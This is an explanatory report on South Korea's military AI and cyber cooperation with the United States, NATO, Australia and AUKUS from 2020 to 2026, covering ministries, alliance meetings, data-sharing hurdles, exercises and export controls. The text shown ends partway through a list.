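# South Korea's military AI cooperation with the United States and other partners

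## Who conducts the cooperation, and how it began

South Korea and the United States have been treaty allies since 1953, and US troops have stayed in South Korea since then to deter North Korea. From about 2020, the two governments began to extend the alliance to military artificial intelligence, meaning software that sorts sensor data, recognises targets, advises commanders or steers drones and robots. South Korea also discusses this technology with NATO, Australia, Japan and other partners. "Cooperation" here can mean a statement of intent in a communique, which is the easiest form to produce, a committee that meets every year, or a working data link between two armies.

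### The South Korean bodies

The Ministry of National Defense (MND) sets defence policy and leads most defence talks with other countries. Until 2026, several of its departments shared responsibility for AI. On 2 January 2026, the ministry moved this work under a new assistant vice minister, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Ministry of National Defense Establishes Assistant Vice Minister to Oversee AI*. That official oversees force policy, informatization, logistics and a new Defense Artificial Intelligence Planning Bureau, which makes defence AI policy and supervises how the military collects and uses data.

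*South Korean Defence Ministry to restore North Korea policy division* (Ji, 2025) reports that the bureau is partly the ministry's old Advanced Force Planning Bureau under a new name, with seven extra posts for AI policy. The ministry also made permanent a temporary division for crewed-uncrewed teaming, in which crewed vehicles operate with drones or robots as one unit. *South Korean Military-AI Integration* (Choi, 2026) attributes the slow progress of earlier years to the lack of a single office in charge of planning and coordination. Foreign partners also had no single office to deal with, but now have one senior official.

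Two agencies do much of the practical work. The Defense Acquisition Program Administration (DAPA), established in 2006, buys weapons and manages development contracts. The Agency for Defense Development (ADD), founded in 1970, is the state weapons laboratory. The MND opened a Defense AI Center at ADD in April 2024 (The Korea Times, 2024). A joint purchase with another country would normally need DAPA's involvement, and joint weapons research would need ADD's.

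Agencies outside the MND run some channels. The National Intelligence Service (NIS), a civilian agency, holds South Korea's membership in the CCDCOE, the NATO-accredited cyber defence centre in Estonia. The foreign ministry handles political relations with NATO.

### The alliance's chain of meetings

The defence ministers of the two countries normally meet once a year in the Security Consultative Meeting (SCM). Pete Hegseth and Ahn Gyu-back, then South Korea's minister, held the 57th in Seoul on 4 November 2025, with foreign affairs officials in both delegations. The U.S. Department of Defense's *57th Security Consultative Meeting Joint Communique* (2025) suggests that ministers can set a direction, fix a target date and assign tasks to lower bodies, but cannot rewrite procurement law. On defence industry, they acknowledged "legal and institutional constraints" and agreed to work on them.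 They also promised to "pursue cooperation" in advanced fields of technology, including AI and crewed-uncrewed teaming, but that passage names no project, budget or completion date.

The chairmen of the two countries' Joint Chiefs of Staff hold a Military Committee Meeting, which in 2025 took place the day before the Security Consultative Meeting (SCM). They discuss the posture of the combined forces and give strategic guidance to the Combined Forces Command, the headquarters that would direct both armies in a war. They then send their report to the defense ministers for endorsement.

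Between the yearly meetings, senior officials use the Korea-US Integrated Defense Dialogue (KIDD) to prepare the ministers' decisions and follow up on them. A South Korean deputy minister and a US deputy assistant secretary led the delegations at its 20th session, in Seoul in September 2021, according to U.S. Indo-Pacific Command's *Joint Press Statement for the 20th Korea-U.S. Integrated Defense Dialogue* (2021). Officials at that level can settle wording and work plans, but they refer large commitments to the ministers.

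Working groups handle the technical work. In 2025 the ministers reviewed the Counter-Missile Working Group and welcomed a Shared Early Warning System, which was to deliver missile warnings to South Korea by the end of the year. The Space Cooperation Working Group covers tracking objects in orbit and sharing the results. The Cyber Cooperation Working Group covers network security, and the two militaries train together in the Cyber Alliance and Cyber Flag events. None of the working groups in the communique focuses on AI, which the ministers left to the Defense Science and Technology Executive Committee (DSTEC) they had announced in 2024.

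### Fewer soldiers and a larger command

South Korea's interest in military AI starts with low birth rates, which are shrinking each year's intake of conscripts. In *The Future of U.S.-South Korea Defense Industry Cooperation on AI and Cybersecurity*, Kang (2026) expects the standing force to fall to about 350,000. Kang, who headed DAPA until June 2022, argues that a force of that size cannot fight across the whole peninsula if it keeps a structure built around manpower. In the Ministry of National Defense's *Preparing for the future battlefield through innovation and cooperation* (2025), Ahn likewise calls AI "no longer optional" as troop numbers decline.

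The search for substitutes now extends beyond combat units. The Army Logistics Command has commissioned a study of AI-powered robots for support work (Asia News Network, *South Korean Army seeks to adopt AI, robotics in combat support*, 2026). In October 2026 the MND opened the first of five planned defence AI hubs, where researchers will train robots to clear mines and dispose of explosives (Jhoo, *Korea unveils 1st defense AI center to power next-generation combat systems*, 2026).

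Kang also points to North Korea, which sent special operations troops, the Storm Corps, to fight on Russia's side against Ukraine. Kang argues that these troops are learning to use drones and electronic warfare in combat, while South Korea's forces have no comparable experience. The evidence for the size of this gap is weaker than the population figures, because it comes from press reports of what the NIS told legislators and a survey of fifteen South Korean defence officials and academics.

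Wartime operational control (OPCON) is command of the combined South Korean and US forces in a war. A US general holds it now. Under a plan the allies agreed in 2015, it passes to a South Korean four-star general once they judge that three conditions are met: South Korea can lead the combined defence, the alliance can answer North Korea's nuclear and missile threat, and the regional security situation allows a stable handover. According to *Korea seeks to complete key OPCON verification, set transfer year by Dec* (Bahk, 2026), these conditions are still the basic framework.

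The allies verify the future headquarters in three stages. The first, initial operational capability, tests whether it can perform its basic functions. The second, full operational capability, tests whether it can carry out its wartime tasks, and the third, full mission capability, tests whether it is ready to take over. In 2026 the allies completed an assessment for the second stage during Ulchi Freedom Shield, their large summer exercise. *Seoul expects substantive progress on OPCON transfer at early 2027 defense talks* (Bahk, 2026) reports that they had not set a target year for the transfer by 30 October, and that the SCM at which ministers might choose one had slipped to early 2027.

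They also disagree about the test. General Xavier Brunson, who commands US forces in Korea, says that changed threats call for new standards, and points to the first quarter of 2029. Bahk (2026) reported in *Seoul pushes back against US signal for OPCON transfer delay* that Seoul wants to keep the agreed conditions and take command in 2028 or earlier.

A South Korean commander of both armies will need to see what US units see and direct them quickly, which depends largely on software. The two forces now run combined operations through the Allied Korea Joint Command and Control System (AKJCCS), which entered service in 2015. DAPA is having it rebuilt by 2029 on a budget of 117.8 billion won (about $85 million), according to The Defense Post's *Seoul Upgrades Joint S. Korea–US C2 System After 10 Years*. Hanwha Systems won the contract for 93.7 billion won. The new version will use AI to analyse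 the battlefield and support decisions, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Hanwha Systems to Rebuild Command and Control System as 'AI Commander'*. The Defense Post also lists real-time language interpretation among the planned features. If Seoul gets its transfer in 2028, a year before the rebuild is due to finish, a South Korean general may well take command with the old system.

### What the two militaries can share

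Data is the most basic thing to share. A program that recognises vehicles in drone footage learns from labelled images, and one trained on desert scenes may do poorly over wooded Korean hills. Kang proposes that the allies exchange training data, simulation environments and records from real operations. They already share missile warnings, which are sensitive but serve a narrow purpose. Training data is harder to share because a large set of images also reveals what a country's sensors can and cannot detect.

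Compatible command systems let one army act on what the other has found. They depend on common technical standards for message formats, definitions and network security. The US defence department is also introducing Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification, a scheme for contractors that hold sensitive unclassified information. Kang wants South Korea to build an equivalent and the two governments to recognise each other's certificates.

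Joint research has been limited. The US Naval Research Laboratory, ADD and the South Korean firm LIG Nex1 tried to develop a guided rocket called LOGIR, which Kang considers the first project in which the two countries were equal technology partners. For AI, Kang suggests that Americans supply the algorithms and system design while South Koreans supply semiconductors, vehicles and fast production. This suits each side's industrial strengths, but it would leave the most important part in US hands, which is hard to reconcile with the MND's stated aim of helping South Korea become one of the world's top three AI powers in defence.

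Each country's access to the other's defence procurement depends more on law than on technology. Kang urges the two governments to conclude a reciprocal defence procurement agreement, which would exempt South Korean firms from US rules that favour domestic suppliers and would let US firms take part in major South Korean research projects. Soldiers test whether the cooperation works in exercises. An exercise can expose a broken data link or a mistranslated order, but a successful one does not prove that the link would survive jamming in a war.

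### From a South Korean sensor to a US unit

Kang's first priority for the South Korean military is a Korea Integrated Command and Control system (KICC), which would connect weapons on land, at sea and in the air with satellites and other sensors. Kang wants it to work with Joint All-Domain Command and Control (JADC2), the US defence department's concept for linking sensors, commanders and weapons across all domains of war. KICC is still a plan with little documentation. Kang's reference for it is a press report about an AI-based command system that the South Korean military intends to deploy by 2029.

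If a South Korean drone spots a mobile missile launcher and the nearest unit that can hit it is American, roughly the following has to happen for the drone's report to be useful.

1. The drone fixes its own position and the time. Kang points out that virtually all South Korean precision-strike and command systems depend on positioning signals and network time, so jamming can spoil a report before anyone has read it.

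2. Software or an analyst decides that the object is a launcher and attaches a level of confidence. A decoy that passes this stage will look like a real target to everyone further along.

3. The drone's control station sends the report into KICC in a format that other systems can read. Kim, Park and Sohn (2022), in *Comparative Analysis and Implications of Command and Control(C2)-related Information Exchange Models*, explain that the South Korean forces already use common message formats, but that a shared format does not guarantee a shared meaning. Two systems may both have a field for "confirmed" targets while one requires a human check and the other does not.

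4. A translation layer converts the South Korean terms into US ones. The United States and NATO use information exchange models for this purpose, which are agreed vocabularies that fix what each term means. Park, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *The Development Methodology of Korea Command and Control Information Exchange Model*, argued that the South Korean military had not yet sufficiently grasped the need for one, and set out a method for building it.

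5. An officer, or a rule that both governments have approved in advance, releases the report to the US network. A gateway between the two networks checks the sender and removes whatever the other side may not see, such as details of the sensor.

6. The US system compares the report with its own tracks, so that one launcher does not appear as two, and proposes a unit to strike it. A commander with authority over that unit decides. OPCON determines who stands at the top of that chain.

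7. The unit's answer travels back by the same route. Without it, KICC might send a South Korean battery against a target that US forces have already destroyed.

Part of this chain exists. Kadidal reports in *South Korea improves Joint Fire Operation System* that South Korea's Joint Fire Operation System (JFOS-K), which matches targets with weapons, is now linked to JADOCS, a US targeting system. DAPA said the link strengthens South Korea's ability to lead joint operations after OPCON transfer. KICC and JADC2 would have to do the same for many more kinds of sensors and weapons, and do it faster.

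In May 2026 the US defence department's AI chief, Stanley (2026), told Congress that AI-enabled warfighting had proved useful in Operation Epic Fury and that the remaining question was how to extend it to more than three million users. Kang's advice that the two countries cooperate from the design stage makes sense, because South Korean engineers who wait for a finished American design may find it hard to fit in later. Choi warns that the whole approach carries a risk, because the more a military depends on one network, the more damage an enemy does by hitting a central node. Seoul or Washington might also mistake a limited North Korean attack on such a node for the start of something much larger.

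### First steps in 2020 and 2021

The first multilateral forum was the AI Partnership for Defense. The Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC), then the US defence department's AI office, launched it in September 2020 at an online meeting of about 100 officials from 13 countries. JAIC listed South Korea among the delegations, along with Australia, Japan, the United Kingdom and others. According to Breaking Defense's *13 nations meet on ethics for military AI* (2020), JAIC hoped to move from principles and policy to technical cooperation on data and algorithms.

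The partnership grew to 16 defence institutions and kept meeting, though its members mostly exchanged experience. At the seventh meeting, which Norway co-hosted, participants compared ways of labelling data and checking its quality, according to CDAO, the office that replaced JAIC. The tenth, in October 2024, was the first in person and dealt with responsible AI (CDAO, *In-Person PfD on RAI Ignites Engagement*, 2024). The eleventh, on 25 June 2025, included presentations on putting prototypes into use. CDAO (2025) credits the forum with advancing interoperability, the ability of different forces and systems to exchange data and work together, but names no dataset or system that the members built jointly. The June 2025 meeting is the latest with a public account, so it is uncertain whether the partnership was still active at the end of 2026.

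The bilateral channel opened on 4 August 2021 with the first meeting of a defence information and communication technology (ICT) Cooperation Committee. Han Hyun-soo, director of planning and coordination at South Korea's Ministry of National Defense (MND), and John Sherman of the US defence department's chief information office led the meeting. Yang reported in *South Korea and the U.S. Agree to Jointly Respond to Cyber Threats* that they agreed to discuss joint responses to cyber threats and to cooperate on command and information-sharing systems. A memorandum of understanding made the committee responsible for coordinating defence ICT policy, and the MND said the committee would meet every year.

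That made it a working arrangement with a mandate and a timetable, although Yang does not mention AI in describing what the two sides agreed. The US defence department described the occasion as a bilateral communications planning conference, according to Ali (2021), in *US, South Korea Discuss Cybersecurity Defense At IT Planning Conference*. The committee later held its third annual session in Hawaii, where the delegations discussed joint assessments of 5G wireless networks and other technologies, according to Potomac Officers Club's *US, South Korea Agree to Strengthen Cooperation on Application of ICT*.

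## NATO's cyber centre and multilateral work since 2022

South Korea joined its first NATO-linked body through its intelligence service rather than its defence ministry. The National Intelligence Service (NIS) applied to join the NATO Cooperative Cyber Defence Centre of Excellence (CCDCOE) in 2019, two years before the defence ministry's ICT committee with Washington first met. The centre admitted the NIS on 5 May 2022, making South Korea the first Asian country to join. The Korea Times' *Korea's spy agency joins NATO cyber defense group* (2022) reports that the NIS represents the country in the centre's training and research and planned to send more staff to Tallinn.

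By then the NIS had taken part in Locked Shields, the centre's yearly cyber exercise, in 2021 and 2022. The admission came ten weeks after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, but TIME wrote that it was unclear whether the war influenced the decision.

South Korea applied under Moon Jae-in, a liberal president who wanted talks with North Korea and avoided direct military alignment with NATO. A former official of his government told SWP, a German research institute, that Seoul wanted NATO's intelligence and expertise to protect itself against cyberattacks from North Korea, China and Russia. Yoon Suk-yeol, a conservative who favoured closer ties with NATO, took office five days after the admission.

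### What the membership involves

Only NATO allies can become sponsoring nations of the centre, and each sponsor has one vote on the Steering Committee, which approves the budget and the yearly programme of work. Countries outside NATO join as contributing participants. According to CCDCOE's *Our mission & vision*, they may take part in the centre's work and sit on the committee but cannot vote. Asia News Network (2022) counted 27 sponsors and five contributing participants after South Korea joined. Japan joined in 2023, and by 2026 the centre had 39 members.

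Membership of the centre does not oblige NATO to help South Korea if North Korea attacks its networks, or oblige South Korea to help Estonia if Russia attacks Estonian networks. The member countries pay for and staff the centre, which, like NATO's other centres of excellence, is outside the alliance's command structure.

The centre does research, training and exercises in the technology, strategy, operations and law of cyber defence. Estonia proposed it in 2004 and founded it with six other countries in 2008, a year after cyberattacks on Estonia made the idea more urgent. Its best-known research is the Tallinn Manual, in which international lawyers work out how existing law applies to cyber operations. Since 2018 the centre has also coordinated cyber defence training for all NATO bodies.

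### Locked Shields and the South Korean teams

In Locked Shields, teams defend simulated networks against live attacks. More than 4,000 people from 41 countries took part in 2026, most of them remotely. CCDCOE's *World's largest cyber defence exercise Locked Shields kicks off in Tallinn* (2026) describes a scenario in which each of the 16 teams plays a rapid reaction force helping Berylia, a fictional ally under attack. Over two days, each team faces about 8,000 attacks on power grids, 5G networks, satellite systems and the battle management systems that armies use to direct units. In 2026 the organisers added an election system.

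Besides keeping the machines running, teams examine digital evidence, answer questions of international law, handle public communication and practise decisions that a national government would have to take.

South Korea has usually shared a team with another country in the NATO-led cyber defence exercise, and its own contingent has grown. In 2023 more than 60 South Koreans from 11 organisations joined a team with Türkiye, according to The Asia Business Daily's *NIS Participates in 'World's Largest' Cyber Defense Exercise for 3 Consecutive Years* (2023). They came from the military, power companies, banks and a university. In 2024 South Korea teamed up with Ireland, and its contingent included the army and the Ministry of Unification, according to The Korea Times' *Korea's spy agency set to join NATO-led cyber defense drill* (2024). In 2025 about 170 people from 47 organisations worked with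 Canada.

The 2026 team, led by Hungary, finished ninth of 16. Szöllősy (2026), in *Locked Shields 2026*, credits it with good results in strategic planning, digital forensics and keeping systems available to users. The ranking is weak evidence of how South Korea would defend its own networks, because a mixed team earned it in an artificial environment.

The MND takes part in Locked Shields under the NIS's lead. It was one of the 47 organisations in the NIS-led group in 2025, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Financial Security Institute Participates in International Cyber Exercise "Lockdshields"* (2025). The ministry has a more direct role in Cyber Coalition, NATO's own annual cyber exercise. Its Cyber Operations Command observed in 2022 and joined in 2023, with three service members in Estonia and eight online, according to The Korea Times' *Korea attends NATO-led cyberdefense exercise*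 (2023). They practised sharing threat information and responding to a simulated attack on national infrastructure.

The same command has joined the US-led Cyber Flag exercise since 2022. It sent seven people the fourth time, according to Digital Watch's *South Korea joins US-led multinational cyber exercise*. The army's Cyber Operations Center has also worked with the NIS in a British exercise, Defence Cyber Marvel, where a joint South Korean and British team won the overall title. These deployments are small and are valuable mostly for the experience they give a few specialists.

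### How much of this concerns AI

Nearly all of this work is ordinary cyber defence. The telecom company KT, which joined the South Korean contingent in 2026, defended satellite communications, Windows servers and web services, according to Digital Today's *KT joins NATO Locked Shields cyber drill for second straight year*. Most of these tasks would have been familiar to network defenders ten years ago.

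Attackers and defenders in the exercise now both use AI. In *Ukraine takes part in Locked Shields 2026 NATO cyber exercise* (Rozouvan, 2026), a representative of the centre says that large language models have become a "massive force multiplier" for both sides and calls this the newest lesson of the year. The Hungarian half of the joint team used its own AI tools for the first time. The South Korean participants therefore saw such tools in use, though Szöllősy does not mention any that the two countries built together.

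The MND took up the same problem in September 2026 at the Seoul Defense Dialogue, its yearly security forum. The programme for the forum's *11th Cyber Working Group* (2026) listed "Responding to Frontier AI Threats", meaning threats from the most capable AI models, as one of its two themes. Cyber cooperation thus involves military AI mainly through network security, and has little to do with the target recognition, drones and command software that dominate the MND's work with Washington.

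### The partnership programme of 2023

South Korea's political relations with NATO are separate from its work with the cyber centre. On 11 July 2023, at the NATO summit in Vilnius, Yoon and Jens Stoltenberg, then NATO's secretary general, adopted an Individually Tailored Partnership Programme. It covers 11 areas, including emerging technologies and cybersecurity, according to *'Tailored partnership' with NATO to boost security cooperation* (South Korean Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2023). SWP considers it a firmer commitment than the 2012 programme, which mostly listed principles. The new programme runs from 2023 to 2026, sets timelines and names the departments responsible on each side.

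Its wording on defence research is still cautious. K-ERC's *NATO의 과학기술협력 기구* (2024), a Korean-language guide to NATO's science bodies, summarises the commitment as one to review opportunities to join multinational projects of NATO's Science and Technology Organization. On interoperability, South Korean forces were to learn more about NATO-led exercises and seek to join them.

The review led to South Korea joining the organisation's enhanced partnership in March 2025, along with Australia, Japan, Switzerland and Ukraine. Its representative now sits on the board that guides NATO's collaborative research, and its scientists can join projects in fields such as medicine, sensing, cyber security and propulsion. NATO's *Relations with the Republic of Korea* (2025) does not list AI among those examples or name a project that South Korea has joined through the partnership.

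At the Washington summit in July 2024, NATO and its four Indo-Pacific partners (Australia, Japan, New Zealand and South Korea) launched flagship projects on military healthcare for Ukraine, cyber defence, disinformation, and technology such as AI. A year later NATO cited ambassadors' meetings on cyber defence and technology, but it named no AI system or dataset from the technology project.

South Korea takes part in NATO's Malware Information Sharing Platform, which members use to exchange data on malicious software. South Korean scientists also worked on DEXTER, a NATO-funded project to detect explosives and firearms in public places by combining several sensors. In July 2024, South Korea and NATO signed an agreement to recognise each other's airworthiness certificates for military aircraft. It was NATO's first such agreement with an Asian country.

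The MND gained its own contacts with NATO. It hosted the first military staff talks with NATO in Seoul in February 2023, and South Korea attended a meeting of NATO defence ministers for the first time in October 2024. Pacheco Pardo (2023), in *South Korea-NATO cybersecurity cooperation*, had urged NATO to deal regularly with the MND, because the foreign ministry or another specialised ministry led most of South Korea's dialogues. More than a year into the programme, Kim and Pacheco Pardo (2024) still called for more resources and closer day-to-day military ties.

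### From partnership to procurement

Under President Lee Jae Myung, who took office in June 2025, the emphasis moved to the defence industry. That month Lee's national security adviser, Wi Sung-lac, agreed with NATO to set up a director-general-level consultation body on the defence industry, New Kerala reports. Lee then attended the Ankara summit in July 2026, where South Korea and NATO opened negotiations on a basic procurement agreement.

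The agreement would settle the legal and administrative terms on which South Korean firms could sell through NATO's joint procurement. Seoul estimates that market at 15 trillion won a year, according to Yi (2026) in *Korea, NATO agree to open procurement talks for $9.9 billion defense market*. South Korea already takes part in NATO projects on ammunition and space. It will also join one on defence materials as an observer, according to Seong (2026) in *South Korea Sees a Path Into NATO's 1.5 Trillion Won Defense Market*.

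In Ankara, Lee also proposed a "Defense Industry Partnership 2.0", under which South Korea and NATO would research, produce and operate weapons together. Lee (2026), in *Keynote Address by President Lee Jae Myung at the NATO Summit*, called AI, drones and robotics decisive in modern war and asked for more joint research, but did not propose a specific AI project.

Signing an agreement would also not be enough to sell such systems through NATO. In *South Korea Wants to Be a NATO Partner, Not Just a Vendor*, Stangarone (2026) notes that sales to NATO members remain bilateral and that few South Korean products meet NATO standards, listing only Hyundai Rotem's K2 tank and two of the company's engineering and recovery vehicles. It is unclear what will replace the partnership programme when its timetable runs out at the end of 2026, since the Ankara announcements dealt with procurement and standards.

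### The dispute over NATO in Asia

South Korean and NATO officials present the cooperation as an answer to threats that cross borders. When the NIS joined the centre, it argued that cyber threats damage individuals, countries and regions, so "close international cooperation is crucial". Mark Rutte, Stoltenberg's successor, stressed the link between Euro-Atlantic and Indo-Pacific security after talks with Lee in February 2026, according to The Tribune's *NATO chief Mark Rutte holds talks with South Korean President Lee Jae-myung*. Lee also told Anadolu Ajansı that July that geography no longer limits security, as reported in *Güney Kore liderinden NATO ilişkilerinde Ankara Zirvesi'yle yeni dönem mesajı* (2026).

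China's government objects to NATO's presence in the Asia-Pacific. On 6 May 2022, the day after South Korea joined the centre, foreign ministry spokesperson Zhao Lijian demanded that NATO "stop provoking bloc confrontation" in Europe and the Asia-Pacific. He was answering a question about NATO's 1999 bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and did not mention the cyber centre (China's Foreign Ministry, 2022).

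Hu Xijin, a prominent commentator associated with the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, attacked South Korea's entry into the centre, writing that if the country turned hostile to its neighbours, "the end of this path could be a Ukraine". Yue Gang, a retired Chinese colonel, was milder, telling the South China Morning Post in *South Korea has joined a Nato cyber defence centre* that China was dissatisfied but understood that South Korea had not joined NATO.

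China formally objected in June, before Yoon became the first South Korean president to attend a NATO summit. Nam (2022) quotes the spokesperson Wang Wenbin as saying the Asia-Pacific lies "beyond the geographical scope of the North Atlantic" and its people oppose any extension of the bloc there. A South Korean presidential official replied that there was "no change to our stance" on Yoon's attendance, and denied that it signalled a turn against China or Russia. Earlier that week, before Wang spoke, another presidential official had said NATO's collective defence "has no relation with us". John Kirby, speaking for the White House, said China had no veto over the meetings South Korea attends and nobody was building an Asian NATO.

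An official Russian statement about South Korea's entry into the centre is hard to find, although Russia has long objected to NATO's eastward expansion and used it to justify the invasion of Ukraine.

The Chinese objection is weak when applied to the CCDCOE, where South Korea has no vote and gains no military protection. It is stronger against Lee's proposal that South Korea and NATO operate weapons together. A senior South Korean official said in Ankara that common standards do "not mean Korea is becoming part of NATO", and expected little effect on relations with China and Russia. That may be right, but a former official has named both countries among the attackers the cooperation was meant to guard against, so Seoul can hardly claim that it has nothing to do with them.

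### Rules for military AI

South Korea's foreign ministry leads a separate effort to agree international rules. The Netherlands held the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in February 2023, and Seoul hosted the next in September 2024, with the MND as co-host. The two countries also sponsor a UN General Assembly resolution on military AI and its effects on peace and security. *UN to use Seoul-led resolution on AI in military for third year* (Nguyen, 2026) reports that the Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament, adopted the resolution for a third year on 30 October 2026 with the support of 171 states. The 2026 text provides for a "structured dialogue" on responsible use. Such resolutions do not bind states, so the MND would have to turn any principles into rules for its own forces. The ministry's part in the UN negotiations is less visible than its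 part in the Seoul summit.

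## AUKUS Pillar II and the joint technology committee, 2024 to 2026

In 2024, South Korea's Ministry of National Defense (MND) began seeking a role in AUKUS, the security partnership that Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States announced in September 2021. Pillar I is meant to provide Australia with nuclear-powered submarines. Under Pillar II, the three countries jointly develop and test other advanced military technology, including AI. South Korea and the United States soon linked South Korea's effort to take part to a bilateral committee, the Defense Science and Technology Executive Committee (DSTEC).

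### How Pillar II works

The three governments organised Pillar II around six areas of technology: undersea systems, quantum, AI and autonomy, advanced cyber, hypersonic weapons and defences against them, and electronic warfare. Two further groups of officials work on innovation and information sharing, which affect all six areas.

In April 2023, teams from the three countries ran drones and ground vehicles together at Upavon in England to detect and track military targets. They swapped AI models and retrained some while the drones were in the air. That December, the three defence ministers announced common algorithms for their P-8A patrol aircraft, so that each country's crews could process data from the others' sonobuoys, the floating sensors that listen for submarines. South Korea received six P-8As in 2024, so it would have an obvious use for such software.

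An outside country can take part in a project without joining AUKUS. In April 2024 the AUKUS defence ministers said they were considering cooperation with Japan. They said they would judge any potential partner on its technological innovation, financing, industrial strength, ability to protect sensitive data, and effect on peace and stability in the Indo-Pacific. Anthony Albanese, Australia's prime minister, said the members were discussing individual projects and had no plan to add a fourth member. A partner would therefore have to negotiate its share of the costs, data and results for each project, and joining one would not entitle it to join the next.

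The sharpest difference between AUKUS members and partners is in export law. Under the US International Traffic in Arms Regulations, a company normally needs a State Department licence to send a controlled part, design file or technical advice abroad. Since 1 September 2024, approved companies and agencies in the three AUKUS countries have been able to share most of these items without a licence, although the most sensitive technologies remain on an excluded list. Australia and the United Kingdom made matching changes to their own rules.

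South Korea has no such exemption. US law does give it the same faster congressional review of large arms sales as NATO members, Japan and a few other countries. This helps when a government is buying finished missiles, but does little for engineers who exchange code every week.

Suppose US and Australian engineers train a model to recognise submarines in sonar recordings, and want a South Korean firm to test it. The US team can send the model to an approved Australian laboratory under the exemption. The laboratory then needs US approval to pass it to the South Korean firm, because US controls still apply to exported data. If the firm improves the model, it has to satisfy South Korea's export rules before sending it back. The engineers may then need new approval to share the next version. A joint project is still possible, but these rules suit hardware that changes every few years better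 than software that changes every month.

### From Melbourne to the leaders' statement

South Korea's interest in Pillar II became public on 1 May 2024, when foreign minister Cho Tae-yul and defence minister Shin Won-sik met their Australian counterparts, Penny Wong and Richard Marles, in Melbourne. Shin told reporters that they had discussed a possible partnership, and that South Korea's defence science and technology would contribute to it. Marles spoke of future opportunities as Pillar II developed.

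The ministers were more cautious in writing. In the Australian Department of Defence's *Australia-Republic of Korea 2+2 Joint Statement* (2024), South Korea "welcomed that the AUKUS countries are considering cooperation with additional partners". The ministers did not identify South Korea as one of those partners, and they named no project or date. Australia could hardly have promised more, because the other two AUKUS members, the United Kingdom and the United States, did not take part in the talks.

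They were more definite about bilateral work, agreeing to exchange intelligence regularly and to work together on technical standards for AI and quantum technology. They also agreed to explore a lasting framework for cooperation between the two countries' forces, because their joint exercises were growing more complex. The Australian Department of Defence said existing joint research projects were "progressing soundly" but did not describe them. Regular intelligence exchanges could help South Korea show that it can protect sensitive data, which is one of the AUKUS ministers' criteria.

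On 17 September 2024, the third anniversary of AUKUS, the leaders of its three member countries said they were consulting Canada, New Zealand and South Korea about possible collaboration under Pillar II. Cooperation with Japan was further along, because the three countries were already exploring with Tokyo how to make their maritime drones work together. The leaders did not specify a technology for collaboration with South Korea.

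### A committee to set priorities

Six weeks later, on 30 October 2024, US defence secretary Lloyd Austin and Shin's successor, Kim Yong-hyun, met in Washington for the 56th Security Consultative Meeting (SCM). They decided to establish the DSTEC "within this year", according to U.S. Indo-Pacific Command's *56th Security Consultative Meeting Joint Communique* (2024). The committee, led by a South Korean vice minister and a US under secretary, would "guide and prioritize" the alliance's work on defence technology. Kim also offered to host a technology conference in 2025, which the committee was to use to review and rank existing projects.

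In the same paragraph, after listing technologies for future cooperation, the ministers added that this included "efforts to identify potential areas of collaboration on AUKUS Pillar II". US and South Korean officials presented the committee as an opportunity to explore Seoul's possible participation, according to Defense Daily's *U.S., South Korea To Establish New S&T Forum* (2024). The United States could not admit South Korea to a project on its own, but it could use the committee to identify a project that suited both countries and then propose it to Australia and the United Kingdom.

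South Korea and the United States had set up bodies with similar tasks before, including a Technology Cooperation Subcommittee in 1990. A new strategy group for defence technology held its first high-level talks in July 2016, with South Korea's vice defence minister as a co-chair (Bertuca, 2016, *Joint U.S.-South Korea defense technology group holds 'high-level' talks*). During President Biden's visit to Seoul in 2022, the two governments extended the 1990 subcommittee into an annual forum on emerging technologies. Breaking Defense reported that AI was on the forum's list, but the organisers chose to start with tracking objects in space.

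In September 2022, vice minister Shin Beom-chul met Heidi Shyu, then US under secretary for research and engineering, and they agreed to set up another high-level channel for regular talks on defence technology (Ji, 2022, *South Korea, US agree to launch high-level dialogue channel*). Two years later, the ministers still saw a need for a committee to set priorities, which suggests that forming such bodies is much easier than getting them to choose and fund projects.

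Both founders of the DSTEC left office within three months of its creation. On 3 December 2024, less than five weeks after the SCM, President Yoon Suk-yeol declared martial law. Kim, who had proposed it to Yoon, resigned and was in custody within days. The National Assembly impeached Yoon that month, and the Constitutional Court removed him from office in April 2025. Austin left office in January 2025, when Donald Trump returned to the White House.

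Senior officials did not mention it at the Korea-US Integrated Defense Dialogue (KIDD) of September 2025 either. In the U.S. Department of War's *Joint Press Statement for the 27th Korea-U.S. Integrated Defense Dialogue* (2025), they promised in general terms to modernise the alliance and to follow up on the August presidential summit.

### The communiques of 2024 and 2025 compared

The ministers discussed the subject again at the 57th SCM in November 2025, when both countries had new governments. They kept AI and the committee but dropped much of the rest.

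| Subject | 56th SCM, October 2024 | 57th SCM, November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| AI | A priority area, "particularly vital" to South Korea's military reform | An area in which the two sides will "pursue cooperation" |
| Autonomy | A priority area in its own right | No mention |
| Crewed-uncrewed teaming | A priority area | An area for cooperation, alongside AI |
| Quantum, future wireless, directed energy | Ministers welcome future cooperation | No mention |
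| AUKUS Pillar II | Efforts to identify areas of collaboration | No mention |
| DSTEC | Ministers decide to establish it before the end of 2024 | Ministers want the first meeting "as soon as possible" |
| Technology conference | South Korea offers to host one in 2025 | No mention |
| Reciprocal procurement agreement | Ministers aim to sign it in 2025 | No mention; ministers acknowledge legal constraints |

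Some of these changes matter less than they seem to. Crewed-uncrewed teaming depends on autonomy because a pilot cannot steer several drones by hand while flying, so the two countries could still work on autonomous systems under the 2025 text. The 2024 wording reflected Defense Innovation 4.0, a reform plan from Yoon's government that the new government had little reason to promote.

The omission of AUKUS is harder to explain away. The US defence department reviewed the whole partnership from June to December 2025, finishing a month after the ministers met. US officials may have preferred not to commit themselves on Pillar II before then. The ministers did not abandon the idea in 2025, but they no longer assigned anyone to pursue it.

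According to the 2025 text, the DSTEC had not held its first meeting by November 2025, more than a year after the ministers announced it. The two governments had also set a date for a procurement agreement, but Kang was still urging them to conclude it in 2026.

### The June 2026 talks

At the next KIDD, in May 2026, the two sides said they wanted to "actively pursue cooperation" on the defence items in the 2025 communique. Those items would include the committee's first meeting, though the U.S. Department of War's *Joint Statement for the 28th Korea-U.S. Integrated Defense Dialogue* (2026) does not name it.

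Six weeks later, on 24 June, vice minister Lee Doo-hee met Emil Michael, the US under secretary for research and engineering, in Washington. According to Yang, in *Three Key Defense Policies Awaiting U.S. Congressional Approval*, they agreed on three things:

- a defence science and technology council at director level, to discuss AI, drones and other advanced technologies
- a consultative body to develop common drone standards and a certification system
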